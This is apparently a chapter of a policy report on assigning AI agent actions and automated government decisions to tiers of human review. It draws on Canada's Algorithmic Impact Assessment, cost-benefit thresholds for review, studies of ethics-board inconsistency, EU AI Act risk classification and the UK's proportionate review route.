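Canada's rules on automated decisions combine the two approaches. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* gives examples alongside a general standard, which is that an administrative decision is one that could affect legal rights, privileges or interests. An AI scheme can go further by using the list to place ordinary cases and the standard only to raise a case's tier. A reviewer can then move a troubling case up, but nobody can use the standard's vague wording to move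 one down. This will put some harmless cases in too strict a tier, but regularly updating the list should fix the common ones.

### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canada has the most developed points system for scoring government AI. Its 2019 directive on automated decision-making requires federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before putting a system into use. The directive covers systems that make or support administrative decisions about clients, which *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) suggests may include AI agents.

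The current questionnaire, dated May 2026, has 65 questions that add risk points and 41 about *mitigation*, meaning what the department has done to reduce the risks. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* divides the risk points as follows:

| Area | Questions | Maximum points | What the questions cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | Reasons for automating, vulnerable groups, legal authority |
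| System | 9 | 17 | Capabilities, developer, who is accountable |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | Whether it can explain its outputs or changes with use |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | The kind of decision |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | Rights, health, money, environment, reversibility, duration |
| Data | 16 | 55 | Personal information, security, bias and accuracy |
| Total | 65 | 169 | |

A department adds up its risk points. If it has earned at least 80% of the 77 mitigation points, it takes 15% off the risk score. The result, as a percentage of 169, determines which of four impact levels applies. The table below lists the current cut-offs and the review each level requires. The descriptions of typical effects come from the April 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, and the expert-review rules come from the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review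 of Automated Decision Systems*.

| Level | Score | Typical effects | Expert review before launch | Who makes the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none; reversible and brief | None | The system may |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate; probably reversible, short-term | At least one expert | The system may |
| III | 51–75% | High; hard to reverse, ongoing | At least one expert | A person must |
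| IV | 76–100% | Very high; irreversible, perpetual | At least two experts, with two independent reports | A person must |

The 2023 text also required the head of the department to approve a Level III system, and the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, to approve a Level IV system. The Canadian government amended the directive in June 2025, partly to strengthen senior officials' accountability, according to its *Progress on AI in government*.

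Some duties apply at every level. Every department must consult its lawyers, test and monitor the system, and tell people how they can challenge a decision, so people still have a means of appeal when the system scores low.

Decision and impact, the two areas most directly related to the stakes, account for only 60 of the 169 points. A system with full marks in both and none elsewhere would score 36%, which is Level II, so it could make final decisions with nobody involved. If a system instead got full marks in the other four areas and none in these two, it would score 64% and be in Level III. Real systems won't be this extreme, because one that can ruin someone's life usually handles personal data and gets points for that. But the score combines how much harm a system can do with how complicated it is, so a complicated system with trivial effects can score higher than a simple one with grave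 effects.

The discount for mitigation can also cause an odd jump between levels. Suppose a system has 95 risk points, or 56%, which is Level III. With 61 mitigation points, the department gets no discount. With 62, it gets the full 15%, the score drops to 48%, and the system moves to Level II, where a person no longer has to make the final decision. Good safeguards reduce risk, so some credit is reasonable, but it should increase gradually and should not cancel the safeguards that matter most to the person affected.

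The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring answer when they don't know the right one. This is a mistake, since not knowing about a system is a reason to examine it more closely. A second assessment just before launch may fill some of the gaps. Expert reviewers may fill others, because the Government of Canada asks them to confirm the impact level first. But Level I systems have no expert reviewer, so a system placed at Level I because of missing answers doesn't get this check.

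The questionnaire also shows how lists become outdated. An early version had about 57 questions, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (Archived)*. A later version had 85, and the current one has 106. A 2023 revision added questions about the effects on people with disabilities.

There is little evidence on how the scores work in practice. The government has changed the scoring method, according to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* (2024), so scores from different years may not be comparable. In one published form, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* gives a machine-learning system for Employment Insurance work 30 risk points and places it in Level I, which requires neither expert review nor a person in its decisions. That level may well be right for software that only sorts work, but the score alone isn't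 enough to tell.

In November 2025 the government released a larger source, a register of 409 AI systems. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) found that 86% of them were for internal use and that the entries said little about the discretion of the staff who work with them. To judge whether the cut-offs are in the right places, someone would have to compare the levels with data on errors, complaints and successful appeals, which neither a list of scores nor a register of systems contains.

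Canada's method also assigns one level to a whole system. This is sensible for software that makes a single kind of decision. But an agent that opens files, writes letters and cancels benefits would get one level for all three tasks, which would be too strict for opening files or too lax for cancelling benefits.

### Log, notify or wait

Agents need levels of review for individual actions, and a simple scheme has three. At the lowest level, the agent acts and records what it did. At the middle level, it announces an action and goes ahead unless a person cancels within a fixed time. At the highest level, it waits for approval before acting.

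The levels differ most when nobody responds. If the reviewer is ill or too busy, an agent that must wait for approval is delayed, while an agent that only has to give notice acts without review.

Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, propose a related scheme that matches oversight to risk. For low risks, people monitor a system and step in when something looks wrong. Their example is software that processes reports of non-serious side effects in clinical trials and passes on the ones it can't handle. For medium and high risks, people take part in the decisions. In sensitive or critical situations, a person has the final say over the system's recommendations. The low-risk monitoring is looser than the middle level described above because it doesn't guarantee anyone a chance to cancel a particular action.

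The log at the lowest tier must be detailed enough for someone to trace and correct an error. Surapani and colleagues want every consequential action to be traceable to a person, within the limits of what that person delegated, and open to challenge afterwards. A log that records only "letter sent", without the letter, the recipient or the instruction behind it, would meet none of these requirements.

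Notice with time to cancel takes little effort and rarely delays the work. It suits actions whose harm starts only after the waiting period, such as a payment due tomorrow. It is useless for an email that discloses a secret, unless the software holds the email until the period ends. It also works only if somebody reads the notice in time, which may not happen on a Saturday night. If staff read 60% of notices in time and recognise half of the bad actions they read about, they stop 30% of the bad actions.

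The office could also notify the claimant, who knows things a reviewer can't find in the file, such as whether she received the renewal form. But people who are ill, frightened or between homes may be among the least likely to open a letter from the benefits office, so their silence is poor evidence that the decision is right. Notifying the claimant is therefore a valuable addition to reviewing a cancellation, but it shouldn't replace the review.

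Kandikatla and Radeljić point out that waiting for approval can hinder urgent decisions, such as those in a medical emergency. In the benefits office, a family with no food needs an emergency payment today, and a mistaken payment costs the office little money. The agent could make such payments and notify a supervisor, while every refusal waits for a person. For simplicity, all 1,000 reviewed actions in the running example wait for approval.

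### When review pays

The criteria rank actions but don't determine where to draw the lines between tiers. To draw them, the office has to compare the harm that review prevents with the burden it imposes. Here the alternative to reviewing an action in advance is not reviewing it at all, whereas in the earlier comparison it was reviewing the decision after it takes effect.

As before, *d* is the detection rate, and *p* is now the chance that an action is harmful. Let *L* be the loss if a harmful action goes ahead and *c* the cost of one review. Without review, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. With review, the harmful actions that the reviewer misses still cause a loss, and the office pays for every review, so the expected total is *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L* + *c*. Review is the cheaper course when

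*p* × *L* × *d* > *c*

Suppose a review costs $3 (five minutes of a reviewer paid $36 an hour), a harmful action costs $2,000, and reviewers catch half of all harmful actions. Review is then worth its cost if *p*, the probability that an action is harmful, is above 3 / (2,000 × 0.5), or 0.3%. If reviewers catch only 5%, the line rises to 3%, so an action has to be ten times as likely to be harmful to justify review.

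The same reasoning gives the line between one reviewer and the panel. The panel should get a case only when the extra harm it prevents exceeds its extra cost. Suppose its three members spend a quarter of an hour each, which costs $27, and catch 80% of harmful actions. Compared with a single reviewer, the panel costs $24 more and catches another 30%, so it pays when *p* × *L* is above 24 / 0.3, or $80. A single reviewer pays when *p* × *L* is above 3 / 0.5, or $6. With these lines the office can place some typical actions:

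| Action | Chance it is harmful | Loss if it is | Expected loss | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a file | 1% | $0.10 | $0.001 | Log |
| Deducting $45 | 4% | $45 | $1.80 | Log, with a running total |
| Changing bank details | 0.5% | $2,000 | $10 | One reviewer |
| Cancelling a benefit | 5% | $2,000 | $100 | Panel |

The 900 single reviews cost the office $2,700 a day, and so do the 100 panel reviews. Giving all 10,000 actions a single review would cost $30,000 a day.

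A poor detection rate can make a whole tier pointless. If single reviewers caught only 5% while the panel still caught 80%, a single review would be worth its cost only above an expected loss of $60. The panel would be worth its cost above about $34 and would be the better choice by $60, so there would be no reason to send any case to a single reviewer. The office would do better to reserve the panel for the most serious cases and only log the rest than to keep 900 nearly worthless reviews.

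Reviewers also refuse some good actions, and *c* should include the cost of those refusals. If they wrongly refuse 1% of good actions and each refusal costs $50 in delay and rework, *c* rises by about 50 cents and the line moves from 0.3% to 0.35%. This change is small, but it would be large if reviewers refused whatever they didn't understand.

An automated check before human review lowers *p* for the decisions that reach the reviewer. Suppose 1% of bank-detail changes are harmful and the check stops 90% of those. Only about 0.1% of the changes that get through would be harmful, which is below the line, so human review would no longer be worth the money. The harmful changes that the check misses are also likely to be subtle, so a person would often miss them too.

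The office can reduce *L* too. Huang and Zhou describe nested limits on what an agent can damage, from a sealed-off workspace to a cap on spending. Their example is Codex CLI, a programming agent that can run fully automatically because its workspace limits the harm. A rule that new bank details take effect after two weeks, with a letter to the old address, could cut a $2,000 loss to $100. The expected loss on each change would then fall from $10 to 50 cents, and the log would be enough.

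These lines are only as exact as the numbers used to set them. *p* is a guess until audits have measured it, and *d* tends to fall as reviewers get more cases, so a line that sends too many cases to review tends to lower the *d* used to justify it. While *p* is unknown, a new kind of action should start in a stricter tier, where its mistakes are more likely to be found.

### Harms without a price

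The formula needs a dollar figure for *L*, but there is no agreed figure for an eviction, a public humiliation or a death. Leaving such harms out would value them at zero. Instead, the office can solve the formula for *L* to find the value implied by where it has drawn the line. Suppose it logs an action without reviewing it, although the action goes wrong once in a thousand times and a $3 review would catch half of the mistakes. That choice makes sense only if the harm from a mistake is valued at less than 3 / (0.001 × 0.5), or $6,000. If the harm is a family losing its home, few managers would want to defend that figure, and the action should move up a tier.

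An average error rate can also hide a much higher rate for one group. Suppose the agent is wrong in 0.1% of cases for most claimants but in 2% for the one in twenty who need an interpreter. The average is just under 0.2%, below the 0.3% line, so nobody would be reviewed, even though the error rate for cases with an interpreter is far above the line. The office should calculate *p* separately for groups it has reason to think the agent serves badly, and review those cases even if the rest go straight to the log.

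Measuring loss in money creates a related unfairness. A mistake that takes away half of a small benefit counts for less than one that takes away a tenth of a large benefit, though it probably hurts the claimant more. Weighting losses by what the claimant has to live on would help, but choosing the weights requires a political judgement.

Some protections shouldn't depend on the formula. If a person has a right to know why the office stopped her benefit, or to have someone hear her side, she has it even when honoring it costs more than the benefit is worth. The formula would also withdraw review when reviewers perform badly, since a low *d* raises the line. If the formula governed a right, an office could escape its duty by performing it poorly.

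One fair objection is that a right to human review is worth very little to a claimant if the reviewer catches only one mistake in twenty. The remedy is to improve the review, for example by giving the reviewer more time or a call with the claimant. The office should therefore first decide which actions, such as stopping someone's only income, must have a person's decision, however much reviewer time this takes. It should then use the formula to divide reviewers' remaining time among everything else.

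## Assigning cases to tiers consistently

Once the benefits office has set the boundaries between tiers, someone has to assign each case to one. In the running example, a panel catches 80% of harmful actions, a single reviewer catches half, and a log stops none. If one supervisor would send a cancellation to the panel and another would send it to a single reviewer, the claimant's protection depends on which supervisor handles the case.

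Ethics boards have the same problem, and researchers have measured it by asking many boards about the same study.

### How often ethics boards disagree

In a telephone survey for *How Do Institutional Review Boards Apply the Federal Risk and Benefit Standards* (2004), Shah, Whittle and colleagues asked 188 review board chairs to rate procedures that researchers might carry out on healthy 11-year-olds. US rules for research on children use three ratings: minimal risk, a minor increase over minimal risk, and more than a minor increase. A board can approve a study with the highest rating only if the study might benefit the children directly.

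A single blood draw was the only procedure that most chairs (81%) rated as minimal risk. For an allergy skin test, 23% chose minimal risk, 43% a minor increase and 27% more than that. So about two-thirds of the chairs could have approved the test in a study with no benefit to the child, and more than a quarter would have had to refuse it.

Shah and colleagues suggest that some chairs may have been unsure how much anxiety a skin test causes, in which case better data would help. But the chairs also disagreed when they had the data. One question described a single dose of an antibiotic with a 1 in 100,000 risk of death and no other side effects. Seven percent called this minimal risk, 30% a minor increase over minimal risk, and 59% more than a minor increase.

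The researchers estimated that a child runs about the same risk of death on a rush-hour car trip across town, which is an ordinary part of daily life. The survey gave the chairs the drug's risk but not the car trip's. Reviewers who have to compare a case with a threshold need a figure for both. That is a good reason for the benefits office to state its thresholds in dollars of expected loss where it can, and not only in words such as "serious".

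The chairs' years on a board made no significant difference to their risk ratings, but their age did. Chairs aged 60 or over rated several procedures as less risky than chairs under 50 did. Chairs who relied heavily on the federal definition of minimal risk rated some procedures as riskier than chairs who hardly used it.

Each chair answered alone, and a discussion with colleagues might have changed some minds. Green, Lowery and colleagues (2006) observed real reviews when they sought approval for one observational study at 43 primary care clinics run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. They had designed the study to qualify for expedited review. Ten sites gave it expedited review and 31 sent it to the full board. One exempted it, although it did not qualify for exemption, and one rejected it as too risky. Because the same department ran all 43 clinics, differences between employers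 can't explain much of the variation.

The reviews took about 4,680 hours of staff time over 19 months, or roughly 109 hours per site. Three-quarters of the sites required at least one resubmission, and 15% required three or more. Yet only 12% asked for any change to procedure or substance, and most of the other changes were edits to the consent form.

Twenty-three sites wanted sections in the consent form that did not apply to the study. Five made physicians sign a consent under health privacy law, although the researchers were not asking about the physicians' health. Twelve sites requested changes that would have increased the risk to participants, and two insisted on them.

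### Measuring agreement

A simple measure of agreement is the chance that two reviewers picked at random would choose the same tier. Squaring the share of reviewers who chose each tier and adding the squares gives an estimate of this chance. For the skin test, the estimate is 0.23² + 0.43² + 0.27² = 31%.

In a small group it is more accurate to count pairs, because a reviewer can't be paired with herself. Green's 43 sites make 43 × 42 / 2 = 903 pairs. The 31 sites that chose full review make 465 matching pairs, and the ten that chose expedited review make 45. Agreement is therefore 510 / 903, or 56%. The same method gives these figures:

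| Case | How the reviewers split | Chance that two agree |
|---|---|---|
| Blood draw (Shah and colleagues) | 152 minimal, 32 minor increase, 2 more | 68% |
| Drug with a 1 in 100,000 risk of death (Shah and colleagues) | 13 minimal, 56 minor increase, 111 more | 44% |
| Allergy skin test (Shah and colleagues) | 43 minimal, 81 minor increase, 51 more | 31% |
| Low-risk clinic study (Green and colleagues) | 1 exempt, 10 expedited, 31 full board, 1 rejected | 56% |

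People who chose among three ratings at random would agree 33% of the time. The chairs' agreement on the skin test was slightly lower, but only because 13 of them gave no rating. Among the chairs who gave one, agreement was 36%.

A statistic called *kappa* corrects for this kind of luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when reviewers always agree and 0 when they do no better than chance. Across all eleven procedures in Shah's results, pairs of chairs who gave a rating agreed 51% of the time on average. They would have agreed 36% of the time by chance, given how often chairs used each rating overall. Kappa is therefore (0.51 − 0.36) / (1 − 0.36), or about 0.23. By a common rule of thumb, "substantial" agreement starts at 0.61.

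Reviewers can agree on the wrong tier. Of the 510 pairs of Green's sites that agreed, 465 (91%) agreed on a full-board review that the study did not need. Only ten of the 43 sites used the tier the researchers had designed the study for. If every site had sent it to the full board, agreement would have been 100% and every site would have put it in too high a tier.

An office that measured only how often reviewers agree on a tier could improve its score by putting every case in the same one. Offices also need to check tiers against evidence other than reviewers' opinions, such as how often an action turns out to be wrong and how much harm the mistakes cause.

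### Shared cases in the UK and Australia

The Health Research Authority runs exercises in which up to about twenty committees review the same real application. *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review* (Trace and Kolstoe, 2017) analysed the minutes from two of these exercises. Every committee considered the application as it would at a full meeting, so the exercises compare verdicts within one tier, not choices of tier.

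One application was for a trial of Chinese herbal medicine against recurrent urinary infections. Nine committees gave a provisional opinion, meaning they wanted changes or more information, and six rejected it. Two of these committees chosen at random would agree 49% of the time. The minutes did not make clear why some had rejected the trial when others with similar concerns had not. The other application was for a study of sleeping boxes for babies who share their parents' bed. Fifteen committees gave a provisional opinion and five rejected it, so two chosen at random would agree 61% of the time.

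The committees' reasons differed more than their verdicts. They raised 130 separate points about the herbal trial, but only eight came up in more than half of the committees. On average, those eight made up 23% of the points a committee raised. The equivalent figure for the sleeping boxes was 35%.

Nobody could answer the committees' questions in these exercises, which probably made the verdicts harsher and more varied. Trace and Kolstoe compare the exercises with a trial in premature babies, for which researchers applied to twelve committees without telling them it was a test. Ten committees asked for a written response, and eight of those then approved the trial. In the end nine approved and three refused. That is 59% agreement, but all three refusals were about the same issue, opt-out consent, under which babies join the trial unless their parents object.

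McWhirter, Eckstein and Warren (2025) used the same method with Australian committees in *HREC Decision-Making and Data Sharing in Clinical Research*, sending them mock applications to reuse data from an earlier clinical trial. In one version, the trial's participants had consented broadly to future uses of their data. Of the six committees that returned records on this version, two approved, two wanted revisions and two refused, so agreement was only 20%. In the other version, the original consent form did not mention future use. Ten committees wanted revisions and two refused, so agreement was 70%.

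These groups are very small, and only 18 of the 188 invited committees sent their records. Those that did may well be more careful than the rest. Many of the committees did not expressly link their decisions to the law or the national guidelines, which is more worrying than the split.

### When disagreement is legitimate

McWhirter and colleagues accept that committees may reasonably disagree, but they want predictable answers where a statute governs the decision. Trace and Kolstoe think some inconsistency is probably inevitable, since new research raises ethical problems that no code has settled, but they distinguish this from inconsistency in applying a code. In the herbal trial, for example, committees read the word "storage" in the UK's Human Tissue Act differently. Better guidance should fix that, because a law should mean the same thing to every committee. But guidance would not have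 persuaded the three committees that thought opt-out consent was wrong in principle.

Tolerating some variation also has a practical benefit. If boards apply different rules, a good study that a single mistaken rule would have blocked everywhere can still start in some places, and the other boards can see what happened. This is little comfort to a claimant who has lost her benefit because of chance variation.

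The benefits office can ask which fact explains the difference. A branch where most claimants have no savings may rightly put deductions in a stricter tier than a branch in a wealthy suburb. Shah's chairs had no such reason to differ, because they were all rating the same hypothetical children. If two supervisors have the same facts and still disagree, they probably differ over a value, such as how much hardship to accept for faster work. Managers should settle that openly, once, and write down the answer, so that supervisors don't each settle it privately many times a day.

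Disagreement can also serve as a warning. Two people could sort each unfamiliar kind of case separately and use the stricter of the two tiers they chose. But if they agreed only as often as Green's sites, they would differ on 44% of cases, and the stricter tiers would soon fill up. At 90% agreement, they would differ on only 10%, which is probably manageable.

### Agreement about AI risk

The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems into tiers, but sources differ on how many there are. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) lists three: unacceptable, high and minimal risk. Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026), in *Self-Service or Not?*, list four, including a "limited-risk" tier for systems with transparency duties, such as chatbots. A system can be in two tiers at once, for example if it is high-risk and also talks to people. Companies do much of the sorting themselves, which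 leaves room for both honest disagreement and deliberate misclassification.

appliedAI Institute's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, a study of 628 German AI startups, is the largest sorting exercise since the Act came into force. Five language models each classified every product from a description on the web, and the study used the majority label. Two human reviewers then checked the labels and discussed any that either doubted. They could not place 69 startups. The study classified each of the remaining 559 by its riskiest product, and the models' label matched the reviewers' final label for 501 of them (90%).

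That figure probably overstates how well people and models agree. The reviewers saw each label before making up their minds, and it is easier to accept a plausible label than to work out a different one. The study also doesn't report how often the two reviewers agreed with each other. A fairer test would hide the models' labels until both reviewers had chosen their own.

Of the 58 labels that the reviewers changed, 57 had been too strict, including 49 that put low-risk startups in the high-risk tier. The models missed none of the 142 startups that the reviewers considered high-risk. Erring on the strict side is safer, but 28% of the 197 startups that the models put in the high-risk tier did not belong there. These models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may do better.

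Many of the hard cases were hard because a fact was missing. Shift-planning software might be low-risk if it uses expected customer numbers, but it can easily become high-risk if it uses the characteristics of individual employees. A company's website often doesn't show which it uses. Two reviewers who guess differently will seem to disagree about the law when they only disagree about the product. Adding a question about the software's inputs to the form would help with this problem, while training reviewers in the law wouldn't.

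Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues (2026), in *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark*, tested a mid-sized language model on 339 invented systems. It recognised 89% of the prohibited systems and 88% of the high-risk ones, but only 29% of the minimal-risk ones. It overused the limited-risk label, which was correct only about half the time. The Act describes prohibited and high-risk systems at length, while minimal risk is whatever remains. The model therefore did worst on the tier the Act describes least, though mistakes there also do the least damage.

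The "correct" answers in this test are imperfect because another model wrote the cases to fit a given tier, and some could belong to two. For example, the researchers concede that a system that manipulates social media posts to influence how people vote could count as either high-risk or prohibited.

People agree more when the question is concrete. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), four raters independently sorted 87 of the Act's requirements into categories. Their overall kappas were in the "substantial" range, although some pairs of raters fell below it. They agreed most about duties to produce documents and least when judging whether a requirement pointed to a risk specific to AI. Sorting legal text is presumably easier than sorting products.

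*Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), a study of AI agents that operate phones, also offers some evidence about single actions. Two people labelled the agents' outputs as safe, unsafe or a failure of ability, without seeing each other's answers. They agreed on 85% of 40 borderline cases, with a kappa of 0.75. This is far higher agreement than among Shah's chairs, and it suggests that tiering actions may be easier than tiering whole projects. However, there were only two labellers, and they had similar jobs and used the same written safety protocol. They also had the instruction, the history and a screenshot, which is much more information than a supervisor has when they see only "suspend payment".

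A model's verdict can depend on how the standard is worded. *RiOSWorld* (2025), a safety test for agents that use computers, used an AI judge to rate the agents' steps. In one case, the agent only opened a note in a text editor to read it. The judge called this step unsafe when the criterion covered only whether the agent had been aware of a risk. The paper describes that verdict as unreasonable, and it was stricter than the verdict under a fuller criterion that also covered the agent's intent. An office that uses a model to assign tiers should therefore test several wordings of the same rule on the same cases before it chooses one, and again whenever someone edits the rule.

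### Standard materials

Patel and colleagues, whose study of everyday failures in hospitals came up earlier, seem to have reduced the inconsistency that Green found. They sent every hospital the same protocol, model application and consent form, which a central board had already approved. Twelve of the 14 hospitals gave the study expedited review, though one of those 12 simply accepted the central board's approval. The other two sent it to the full board. Among the 13 hospitals that decided for themselves, two boards picked at random would agree 72% of the time, compared with 56% in Green's study.

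The materials may have helped, but this comparison can't show it because no group of hospitals went without them. The study was also easier to classify than most, since nurses filled in anonymous cards about faulty processes and no patients took part. The two studies used different boards, several years apart. Patel and colleagues credit both the materials and the nature of their study.

The boards' decisions on consent are a further reason for doubt. The central board had approved the study with verbal consent, and the model application reflected this, yet 12 of the 13 independent boards required a consent form. Habit or local policy probably explains why nearly all of them departed from the application in the same way, and it may explain some of the agreement on tiers as well.

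Testing whether standard materials make decisions more consistent would require sending the same case to several boards and including the standard application for a randomly chosen half. This would be slow with hospitals, but the benefits office could run a similar test in an afternoon. It could give ten supervisors a bare description of an action and ten others a completed form, then compare how often supervisors within each group agree.

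### Central assignment

Having one team assign every case to a tier prevents disagreement between teams. Green and colleagues recommend central review as one possible reform, with each site free to opt out. Hospitals have been reluctant to do this, and only one of the 14 that Patel studied accepted the central board's decision, despite strong encouragement.

Central review also creates work. US rules now require many multisite studies to use a single review board. Participants in a workshop described in *Implementation of single IRB review for multisite human subjects research* wanted more exceptions. They said that for studies that qualify for expedited review, arranging for one board to act for every site often takes more effort than getting separate approval at each.

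Much of that effort goes into coordinating separate institutions, and an organisation that runs its own AI agents can avoid most of this coordination. One team can maintain the list of actions and their tiers, and software can apply the list everywhere at once. Consistency is harder to achieve across the EU. The appliedAI Institute warns that national authorities may interpret the Act differently and wants them to coordinate.

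Centralising removes disagreement between teams, but a single team may still put the same case in different tiers on different days. The office can test for this by mixing cases the team tiered months ago into its new work, with the names and dates changed. If the team repeats its earlier decision for 45 out of 50 cases, it agrees with itself 90% of the time. The five cases that changed tier are likely to show where the rules are unclear. The same test works when a model assigns the tiers.

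### Decision tools

A decision tool turns the rules into a series of questions and works out the tier from the answers. Two people can get different tiers for the same case only if they answer a question differently.

People can easily misunderstand the questions used to assign cases to tiers. Schnitzer and colleagues built a tool for classifying systems under the AI Act and tested it with employees of a large international company. They watched 11 people use it, then had 67 others use it alone. Some participants had trouble with the first idea, whether their software was an "AI system" at all. "Safety component" was also difficult, partly because the Act and the EU's machinery law define it differently, so someone who knows the machinery law could confidently give the wrong answer. On the question about prohibited practices, several participants considered how someone might misuse their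 system, although the question was about its intended use.

Of the 67 who worked alone, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions. Nine of them named the question of whether other EU product laws require an outside body to assess the product. Answering it required knowing the details of about twenty laws. Only six of the 67 opened an expert's contact details, although participants rated having an expert available as very helpful.

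The study can't show whether the tool makes people more consistent, because each participant classified their own system. It does show that questions should ask for facts the person already has and leave the legal conclusion to the tool. For the benefits office, "Does this action stop or reduce a payment?" is better than "Does this action have a significant effect on the claimant?" A supervisor can answer the first from the file, but to answer the second, she would have to decide the tier herself.

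### Precedent files

A precedent file records past cases, the tier each received and the reason. It suits people who find it easier to compare a case with another case than with a definition. Participants in Schnitzer's study opened definitions and examples more often than any other form of help, and the researchers call for an official catalogue of classified examples.

The European Commission has gone some way towards consistent classification by publishing draft guidelines on high-risk AI systems. They came out on 19 May 2026, more than three months late according to DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026). WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High Risk* (2026) describes them as combining general principles with examples from various sectors. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the guidelines are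 not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But national authorities are likely to follow them, which may matter more for consistency than their legal status.

Examples can help models too. In RiOSWorld, adding a few worked examples to the judge's instructions clearly helped with risks from users' requests, which vary widely. It made little difference for risks in the agent's surroundings, such as dangerous web pages, where the cases within each category were similar. A precedent file is therefore probably most useful for a mixed category like "send an email" and least useful for a uniform one like "open a file".

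Precedents also go out of date. appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database* (2024) lists 641 AI systems with a tier for each, but the analysis dates from 2023, before the final Act. As appliedAI Institute points out, it therefore doesn't account for a later provision that exempts some systems on the high-risk list from that tier. A company that copied a "high-risk" label from the database might take on duties the Act doesn't impose on it.

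Each entry in the benefits office's file should record the version of the rules that applied and the facts that decided the tier. When a rule changes, the office can then search for entries based on it. A precedent can also be wrong from the start, and following it repeats the error in every similar case. There should be a way to challenge an entry, and the office should send any correction to everyone who used it.

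### Shared mock cases

The British and Australian exercises are good at finding disagreement, but it's unclear whether they reduce it. The Health Research Authority uses the results for training, but Trace and Kolstoe do not show that committees agree more afterwards. Comparing one round with the next wouldn't be enough to show this, because some applications are more contentious than others. Committees agreed less about the herbal trial than about the sleeping boxes, and the difference probably had more to do with the applications than with the committees.

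The committees also knew they were taking part in an exercise. Some seem to have commented too much, and others made curiously few comments. The benefits office can avoid this by mixing mock cases into the ordinary queue.

Suppose the office asks ten supervisors to tier the same action, a one-week suspension of a benefit after a missed appointment. Two choose the log, five choose a single reviewer and three choose the panel. Of the 45 possible pairs of supervisors, 1 + 10 + 3 = 14 agree, or 31%. When they discuss the case, they find that the three who chose the panel had assumed the claimant's rent was due that week. The office adds a question about rent to the form and, a month later, slips a similar case into the queue. This time one supervisor chooses the log, eight choose a single reviewer and one chooses the panel. Now 28 pairs agree, or 62%.

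One such case is weak evidence, so the office should use twenty or thirty, mostly close to the lines between tiers, where supervisors are most likely to differ. Half the supervisors should keep the old form for a while, so the office can tell whether the new question or just the practice made the difference.

The office must then check whether the eight chose the right tier. If 6% of these suspensions are wrong and each wrong one costs a claimant $300, the expected loss is $18 per suspension. That is between the $6 line for a single reviewer and the $80 line for the panel, so the eight are right. If it later turns out that 30% are wrong, the expected loss is $90, and only the supervisor who chose the panel was right.

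## Keeping cases from being steered to lighter review

The supervisors who tiered the mock cases had nothing to gain from one tier or another, but people who want something approved usually do. Suppose a branch manager wants the benefits agent to start sending letters that demand repayment. She fills in a form that determines how closely the office reviews this new task before launch, and the lighter tier would let her start sooner. She may wrongly get the lighter tier because she misread a question, which is honest *misrouting*, or because she slanted an answer to get it, which is *gaming*.

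Wrongly sending a case to lighter review is as risky for the claimant when it's an honest mistake as when it's deliberate. But the office needs to know which it was, because a clearer form helps someone who misread the old one and also shows someone who is gaming it which answers to give.

### Telling mistakes from gaming

A single wrong form rarely reveals intent, so most of the evidence must come from patterns across many forms. Honest mistakes should go in both directions, while people gaming the system would aim only for lighter review. Melinda Young, writing for Relias Media, quotes an official at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia who sees errors in both directions. Some researchers apply for expedited review when their studies could be exempt, and about 10% of studies come in as exempt but don't qualify. The official's explanation is that researchers want the least oversight they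 can get. A retired board director in the same article thinks the definitions are hard and nobody is trying to get away with anything. Neither offers data on motives, and the 10% figure is consistent with both views.

Even if most errors favor lighter review, that doesn't prove gaming, since people who believe in a project may sincerely underrate its risks. The office can learn more by changing something and seeing how the errors change. If it rewrites a confusing question, honest errors on that question should fall. If heavy review gets slower, gaming should rise, but misreadings shouldn't.

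The office can also compare the form with what the manager wrote for other readers. If she says on the form that staff will check every letter, but her budget request includes no staff time for checking, one of the two documents is wrong. OHRP did something similar in the Michigan catheter case when it compared the published article with Hopkins's account of the project.

### The UK's lighter route

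In 2022 the Health Research Authority (HRA) had to transfer a "high number" of applications from proportionate review, the lighter route, to full meetings because the applications did not meet the criteria, according to its annual report on its English committees. The report gives no figure. In September 2022 the HRA published its five-minute toolkit of fixed questions as a separate tool for all applicants. The announcement of the *Proportionate Review toolkit* presents it as a way to spare applicants the delay of a transfer, so the regulator was treating the errors as honest mistakes.

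That was probably right, because gaming this system is unlikely to be worthwhile. The lighter route took a median of 20 days in 2025. The median for a committee's final opinion was 28 or 29 days, depending on who sponsored the study, according to the HRA's *Research applications in the UK reviewed faster than ever in 2025*. The applicant could therefore save about eight days. If a transfer delays her by two weeks, she saves time on average only if her chance of getting past both the staff and the sub-committee is above 14 / (8 + 14), or 64%.

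To deal with repeat attempts, the HRA's *Proportionate Review toolkit* also requires applicants to disclose whether the sponsor, the lead researcher or the HRA has advised that the study is unsuitable for the lighter route. If the answer is yes, the study goes to a full meeting. An applicant who lies can't later claim to have been confused about what to disclose.

The lighter route's share of studies fell from 33% in 2018 to 21% in 2021 and 2022, then rose to 23% in 2023, 27% in 2024 and 30% in 2025. The table combines the Health Research Authority's counts of proportionate reviews with the yearly totals in its *Research Ethics Committee review*.

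| Year | Proportionate reviews | All other reviews | Proportionate share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1,738 | 3,538 | 33% |
| 2020 | 1,006 | 3,411 | 23% |
| 2022 | 831 | 3,216 | 21% |
| 2023 | 929 | 3,128 | 23% |
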